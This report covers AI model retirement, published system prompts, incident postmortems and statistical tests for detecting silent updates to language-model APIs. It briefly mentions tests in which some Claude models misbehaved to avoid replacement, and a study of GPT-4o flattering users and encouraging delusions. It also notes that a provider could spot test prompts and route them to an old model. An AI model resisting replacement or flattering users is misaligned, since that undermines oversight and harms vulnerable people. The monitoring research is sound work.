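| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
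| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |

Anthropic now gives much shorter notice before retiring models. In 2024, its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for most models, and guaranteed at launch that each would stay available for at least a year.

OpenAI appears to have broken its own six-month notice rule for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The rule allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's retirement page lists no such reason for these models. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

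People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had the least time. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had withdrawn the model once before, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back because some users needed longer to adjust and preferred its conversational style. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business customers kept it inside customised chatbots until 3 April.

A retirement notice should list every name that will stop working. When OpenAI announced shutdowns for 2026, a developer replying to its *Deprecation notice* pointed out that the list included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the snapshot it pointed to. Customers who had followed good practice by using the snapshot couldn't tell whether they would lose it. OpenAI's current page usually lists both, and programs can look up a model's shutdown date.

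### Research on retired models

Sixty days may be enough for a company to move its software to a newer model, but it is short for research. A study can take a year to reach publication, and reviewers may ask for another experiment. For example, Apollo Research and AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but Anthropic retired the model on 30 November 2026. Other researchers can no longer check those results through Anthropic's API. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-5, which METR tested, on 11 December.

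In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It also cited some users' attachment to particular models, the possibility that models have interests that matter morally, and fictional tests in which some Claude models misbehaved to avoid replacement.

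Preserving the weights means Anthropic could bring a model back, but researchers can't use it in the meantime. The company says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. So far, it has made an exception for Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still choose it in the Claude app and that anyone can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models.

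OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging paid dedicated capacity with its sales team, though most academics probably can't afford it. Another cloud provider may also keep a model available for longer. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. Results from another provider aren't always comparable, because its filters and other settings may differ.

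A developer could offer research access more cheaply by running each retired model for one week every three months to process requests that researchers submitted in advance. This schedule would be useless for a product but adequate for many replications. The developer should give priority to models whose system cards or outside evaluations people still cite.

### Published system prompts

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt, so publishing the prompt is a simple way to disclose many updates. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its website and mobile apps, with several dated entries for some models, so readers can compare them. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated who the US president was, because the model might otherwise get the name wrong. Anthropic dropped this line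 for Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data.

The prompts can also reveal changes elsewhere in the system. Anthropic explains in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 that its safeguards redirect some questions from the more capable Fable 5 to Opus 5, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic has kept these core prompts reasonably current. For example, Willison found a new paragraph about illegal drugs in the prompt for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. But the prompts are incomplete. When Willison asked the model about a missing section, it described further instructions that Anthropic adds when a user has memory, web search or other features switched on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, though Willison had already noticed that Anthropic left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Anthropic's *System prompts* also covers only the website and mobile apps,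 so it would not have helped programmers who used Claude Code in April 2026, when a new instruction made its code worse.

xAI began publishing prompts after a scandal. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and it posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see the history of edits.

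That didn't stop Grok from making frequent antisemitic comments two months later. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan attributes these to another unauthorised prompt change and notes that xAI's risk framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures to prevent such changes. The edit history on GitHub shows when xAI last changed the published file, but not when it last changed the prompt Grok actually uses, so outsiders can't confirm that the two match.

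Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the chatbot would produce a signed record of the prompt it was using. Outsiders could check this record against the published prompt, but attestation might slow the system down. Until it is practical, a developer can at least date every edit, publish the instructions for each tool, and say which products the published prompt covers.

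### Anthropic's report on three faults

When a developer learns only from user complaints that a model's behaviour has changed, it should give users an incident report instead of an ordinary notice. Chan thinks the report should describe the incident and its severity, the investigation, the repair, and what the developer will do differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, covers all four.

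| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Not given |
| Software dropped the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not given |

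The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long prompts. On 29 August, a routine change meant to spread work more evenly between servers sent many more requests to them. The second fault was an error in token selection that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third fault was in how the software found the most probable candidates for the next token. On Google's TPU chips, it used a fast approximate search that occasionally returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause.

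None of these faults changed a model's weights or name, so a researcher who used a snapshot of Sonnet 4 would still have got some bad answers that August.

Anthropic also reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This may look inconsistent with 0.8% of requests, but small shares add up for people who send many messages. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 45 does is:

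1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30, or 30%

The requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. An incident report should include the shares of both requests and users affected, since either figure alone can mislead. It should also give separate figures for each provider. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

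Anthropic was frank about why it took so long to find the faults. Its tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with the change made that day.

Anthropic's main omission was a measure of how much worse the affected answers were. It also gave no shares for the second and third faults. The full report appeared on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. An earlier notice, which Willison quoted, had described only 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 and a related problem in Opus 4. Anthropic was still right to publish a partial notice early, provided readers could find the corrections later.

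### Later incident reports

Anthropic published a similar report in April 2026 on the three changes that had made Claude Code worse, again giving specific dates and causes. Anthropic explained, for instance, that several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to write less. Staff found a 3% drop on one test only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests. But Anthropic did not report what share of users or requests each change had affected, so the April report was less informative about severity than the one from 2025.

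Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. Its tests still missed the Claude Code faults at first. Anthropic then promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

Anthropic seems not to have published another detailed report on degraded quality by early December, though its status page still covers shorter incidents. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports a rise in errors on 27 November but doesn't give the cause or the share of requests affected. A brief entry is more acceptable for that kind of fault, because users can see when a request fails but can't easily tell when answers have become worse.

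### A sample notice

Suppose a company called Alder retrains its chatbot model, Larch 3, to give shorter answers and refuse fewer harmless medical questions. It could publish this notice two weeks before the change:

| Item | Notice of 16 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Versions | "larch-3-2027-02-16" replaces "larch-3-2026-11-03". |
| Date | The alias "larch-3" and the Larch app switch to the new version on 2 March 2027 at 10:00 UTC. |
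| What changed | Alder trained the model further on short answers and harmless medical questions. The system prompt and filters are the same. |
| Expected effects | Answers should be about a quarter shorter, with fewer unnecessary refusals. |
| Tests, old and new (2,000 prompts each) | Refuses harmless medical questions: 12%, now 5%. Agrees with users' false statements: 8%, now 11%. Helps with harmful requests: 1.1%, now 1.3%, a difference that could be chance. |
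| Known regressions | The model agrees with false statements more often. Answers in Hindi sometimes leave out steps. |
| Not yet repeated | The outside biology tests in the system card apply only to the old version. |
| How to go back | API customers can request the old snapshot by its full name until at least 2 September 2027. App users can select "Previous version" in settings until 1 May. Researchers can apply for access after those dates. |

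## Detecting changes that were not announced

Outsiders can look for a change by sending a model the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. But even an unchanged model gives varying answers, so they first have to work out how much variation to expect. Researchers have developed tests of this kind that are cheap enough to run every hour. An alarm from one of these tests is good evidence that something changed, but it gives little information about what changed or whether it matters.

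### How many prompts a test needs

A model usually generates text partly at random. Answers can vary slightly even at temperature zero, because the provider processes many users' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. One different answer therefore does not show that the model has changed.

Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless medical questions, and a tester wants to know whether an update has raised this to 14%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts needed each time is:

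n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / (0.14 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,030

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two refusal rates vary by chance. The tester therefore needs about 1,030 prompts before the update and another 1,030 after it. With only 100 each time, the tester would have about a 14% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,830 prompts each time, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

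The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so a tester can't reach 1,030 by rewording 100 questions about ten times each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six versions of most questions but treats each question, not each version, as the independent unit. Asking the same questions both times and comparing the results question by question reduces the noise.

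Testers who run many tests will get false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on an unchanged model, would give about 18 a year. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares many features of a model's writing, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. With 20 independent features, each tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The paper uses the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 features, this lowers the threshold for each to 0.25%, which makes small changes harder to detect.

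A finding of no change also needs a margin of error. If a model refuses 10 of 100 prompts both times, the true rate could have moved by about 8 percentage points in either direction. With 1,030 prompts each time and the same refusal rate, the margin is about 2.6 points. Kaplan wants researchers to report how large a change they could have missed, and to check their method by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference.

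### The 2023 ChatGPT study

The best-known study of changes in a deployed model is from 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers were not uncovering a secret update, but they found large differences in GPT-4:

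| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identifies numbers as prime or not | 84% | 51% |
| Writes code that passes the tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers opinion-survey questions | 98% | 22% |

Random variation between runs could not explain differences this large. On the opinion survey, for instance, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the researchers ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed.

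Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a model's abilities are different from its behavior on a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can change the behavior while leaving the abilities mostly intact. In the code test, for example, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers ran it unedited. Without those marks, the June version did better than the March one.

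The prime-number test had a different problem, which was that every number in the first version of the study was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tested 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that neither version could tell primes from non-primes.

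Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers, and this fairer test produced the 84% and 51% in the table. The two results seem to conflict, since a model that always guesses "prime" would now score only 50%. The probable explanation is that the critics had excluded numbers with factors below 30, while the researchers had included easy ones such as 16,450, which the March version recognised as even. The March version was also better at following the instruction to work step by step. The June version did not follow it, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 60%.

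The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it lost an ability. The critics accepted that this distinction matters less to a company whose software has stopped working. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Average scores can also hide changes. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

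### Comparing samples of answers

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed doesn't have to mark its answers as right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself:

1. The tester collects a reference sample, for example ten answers to each of 25 prompts. To detect a change over time, this sample comes from the same endpoint at an earlier date.
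2. The tester later collects a second sample with the same prompts and settings.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. It then checks whether answers are more alike within each sample than between the two samples. If the model is the same, there should be little difference.
5. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the program mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation many times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of these random ones, the test reports a change.

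In simulations, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as rounding a model's weights more coarsely or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the models themselves for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave output that differed measurably from this reference. Each check cost less than $1.

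Other researchers got worse results with the same method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method detected coarser rounding in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach 5% by chance. The paper also reports large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because they ran on different software. A tester would need stronger evidence than this test can give to accuse a provider of substituting a cheaper model.

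*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for continuous monitoring. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set. It adds up the evidence from successive comparisons, so a small but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. The researchers tested it by changing a model on their own server. The monitor detected a new model version, different serving software and coarser rounding at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

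In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. This is one of the few cases in which a provider has confirmed an outsider's alarm, and the change did not involve retraining the model.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the pattern of choices can help identify a model. The test uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. They designed it for resellers that may substitute a cheaper model, and it needs a trusted endpoint for comparison. To detect a developer's change to its own model, testers would have to compare its answers with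 ones recorded before the change.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. As in evaluations before release, a tester who can see these probabilities needs far fewer requests.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The provider returns the logarithms of the probabilities of up to 20 candidates for that token. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests before comparing two periods. An invented example with three tokens shows the calculation:

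| Candidate token | Average log probability before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| C | −2.5 | −2.3 | 0.2 |

The average difference is 0.2. As in the comparison of answers, the researchers shuffle the requests between the two periods to find out how often chance would produce a difference that large.

Prompting a model with the letter "x" can reveal a change in, say, its medical advice, because retraining usually alters weights throughout the model and so slightly shifts its answers to unrelated prompts. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, was harder to detect because it changes the model much less.

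The main limitation is that most providers don't return these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, only 23% of the working endpoints the researchers tried returned them. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold them, as the attack by Carlini and colleagues showed.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Because the test was so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could use it on a large scale. They monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 for each year that they watched an endpoint:

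| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. For each hour, they compared the previous 24 measurements with the next 24. They reported a change only if the average difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A difference of 1.0 means the probability of a typical candidate token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. Some changes that the method could detect in the laboratory might therefore have gone unreported in this study. The zero for OpenAI means only that the researchers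 found no large shift in the models they watched.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. But about 150 of the 189 endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models, so most of the changes were likely to appear at those endpoints. The rates for individual providers are also uncertain. Crusoe's, for example, is based on a single change.

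In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about the changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so all 37 remain "suspected". The researchers call the changes undisclosed, but they don't describe a systematic search of the providers' changelogs.

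### Prompts on which a model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detecting changes in models whose providers return only text. The test uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied.

A model gives each possible token a score, and the temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favours the highest one. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, A and B, is:

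P(A) / P(B) = e^((score of A − score of B) / T)

Leaving aside all other tokens, if A and B have the same score, the software picks each half the time. If a small update then raises A's score by 0.05, A's share rises from 50% to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01. An ordinary prompt, where one token is already far ahead, would not reveal the update at the lower temperature, because that token's share is nearly 100% both before and after.

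The test has three steps:

1. The tester sends many one-token prompts to the model, three times each, at the lowest available temperature. Prompts that get more than one answer are border inputs.
2. The tester sends five of these prompts 50 times each and records how often each answer appears.
3. At each later check, the tester sends each of the five prompts three more times. If the model now nearly always gives the same answer to each one, it has probably changed.

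Three identical answers to one prompt would be weak evidence that the model had changed, because an unchanged model that was equally likely to give either of two answers would repeat itself this way a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of the 131 endpoints they checked. They also monitored an earlier selection of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was a real change that had been announced, since it matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two others may have had a similar cause.

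The two papers by Chauvin and colleagues estimate what it would cost to check one endpoint every hour for a year, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 |
| Comparing samples of answers | $146 |
| Border inputs | $2.20 |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 |

At these prices, a university or consumer group could monitor hundreds of models. But using border inputs this way requires a low temperature, which testers can no longer set on some of the newest closed models. The method also fails when a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning. The cheapest tests may therefore work best on open-weight models and older closed ones.

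### The Silent Updates scorecard

A detected change is silent only if the provider didn't announce it, so someone also has to check the public record. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall examined what providers publish and what their APIs report about each version, but did not measure whether the models' behaviour had changed over time.

Their scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups, covering subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety tests. The answers come from documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. For pages that had changed, Abraham and Bucknall also looked at archived copies from up to a year earlier. The maximum score is 37 points, or slightly less for companies without a chatbot:

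| Company | Points | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54% |
| Google | 18 | 49% |
| DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI | 15 each | 41% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34% |
| Meta | 8 | 22% |

Abraham and Bucknall also rated seven companies that host other developers' models, using four separate questions. Six scored three out of four, and Fireworks scored two. Fireworks also had the highest rate of suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring, but a one-point difference and nine suspected changes are too little evidence to show that the score and the rate are connected.

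A low score means that outsiders can't verify a company's practices, not that the company secretly changes its models. A high score is also limited evidence that a company announces changes, because some questions give credit for features that help researchers in other ways, such as a list of available models.

Abraham and Bucknall's most important finding is that, for all nine developers, there was no public way to confirm that the API was serving the same model that the company's latest safety evaluation had tested. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its report, but outsiders still have to trust that the API's label is correct and that the surrounding prompts and filters match those in the tests.

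Independent testing could partly fill this gap, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict or might restrict it. Cohere, despite its high score, prohibits using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which they could apply to some tests. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a rule, and the press reported that benchmarking was one of the concerns. A monitoring group with no competing product is at less risk, but written permission would be safer.

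A future study could combine the scorecard with continuous monitoring. For each change detected, researchers would search the provider's changelog for an entry from around the same date, then report how many changes had no entry. This would give the first real estimate of how common silent updates are, which neither the scorecard nor the 37 suspected changes can provide.

### Finding out what a change means

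Detecting a change doesn't show what caused it, because new weights, a different system prompt, a stricter filter and new hardware can all shift a model's answers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or hidden prompt. If the provider won't explain the change, a tester can rule out some causes by checking whether the same model changed at other hosts on the same day. A change at several hosts would suggest a new version, while a change at only one would suggest a cause specific to that host.

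When a test detects even small changes, it is also hard to judge which ones matter. At Chutes, one of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the candidate tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. A large statistical difference may be harmless, while a small one may affect a few dangerous requests. After a test flags a change, the tester therefore has to run a larger test of the behaviour that matters, such as the refusal test with 1,030 prompts. For comparison, the tester needs results from before the change or access to an old snapshot.

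The larger test can miss a change if it uses only one setting. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a version trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that the tests had missed. Kaplan created the problem deliberately in a small model, so it is unclear how often this happens in commercial products. But repeating a safety test with reasoning off costs little where the provider allows it.

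Kaplan also found that the change was concentrated in particular behaviours, such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests. A single score for all the behaviours would have hidden the change. Testers should choose the important behaviours in advance and report each one separately, correcting for the number of tests.

Changes that affect only some users are the hardest to detect. Suppose a provider sends a random 5% of requests to a new version that refuses 14% of harmless questions instead of 10%. The overall refusal rate rises only to 10.2%, and a tester would need about 356,000 prompts both before and after the change to detect this increase with the same power. If the provider instead assigns whole accounts to the new version, as companies often do when they try out a change, a tester with one account may never see it. Several accounts in different countries and on different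 plans would help, though many providers limit how many accounts one person can have. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

Monitoring an API can miss what happens in a chatbot. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Half took place on the ChatGPT website and half through API models that OpenAI provides for studying the chatbot's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction to API results.

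Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Each combination of model and access route had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain. Research assistants had to copy every message on the website by hand, which is why few people test chatbots this way. A developer could make this work much easier by letting approved researchers send automated prompts to the same system its users use, including its filters and system prompt.
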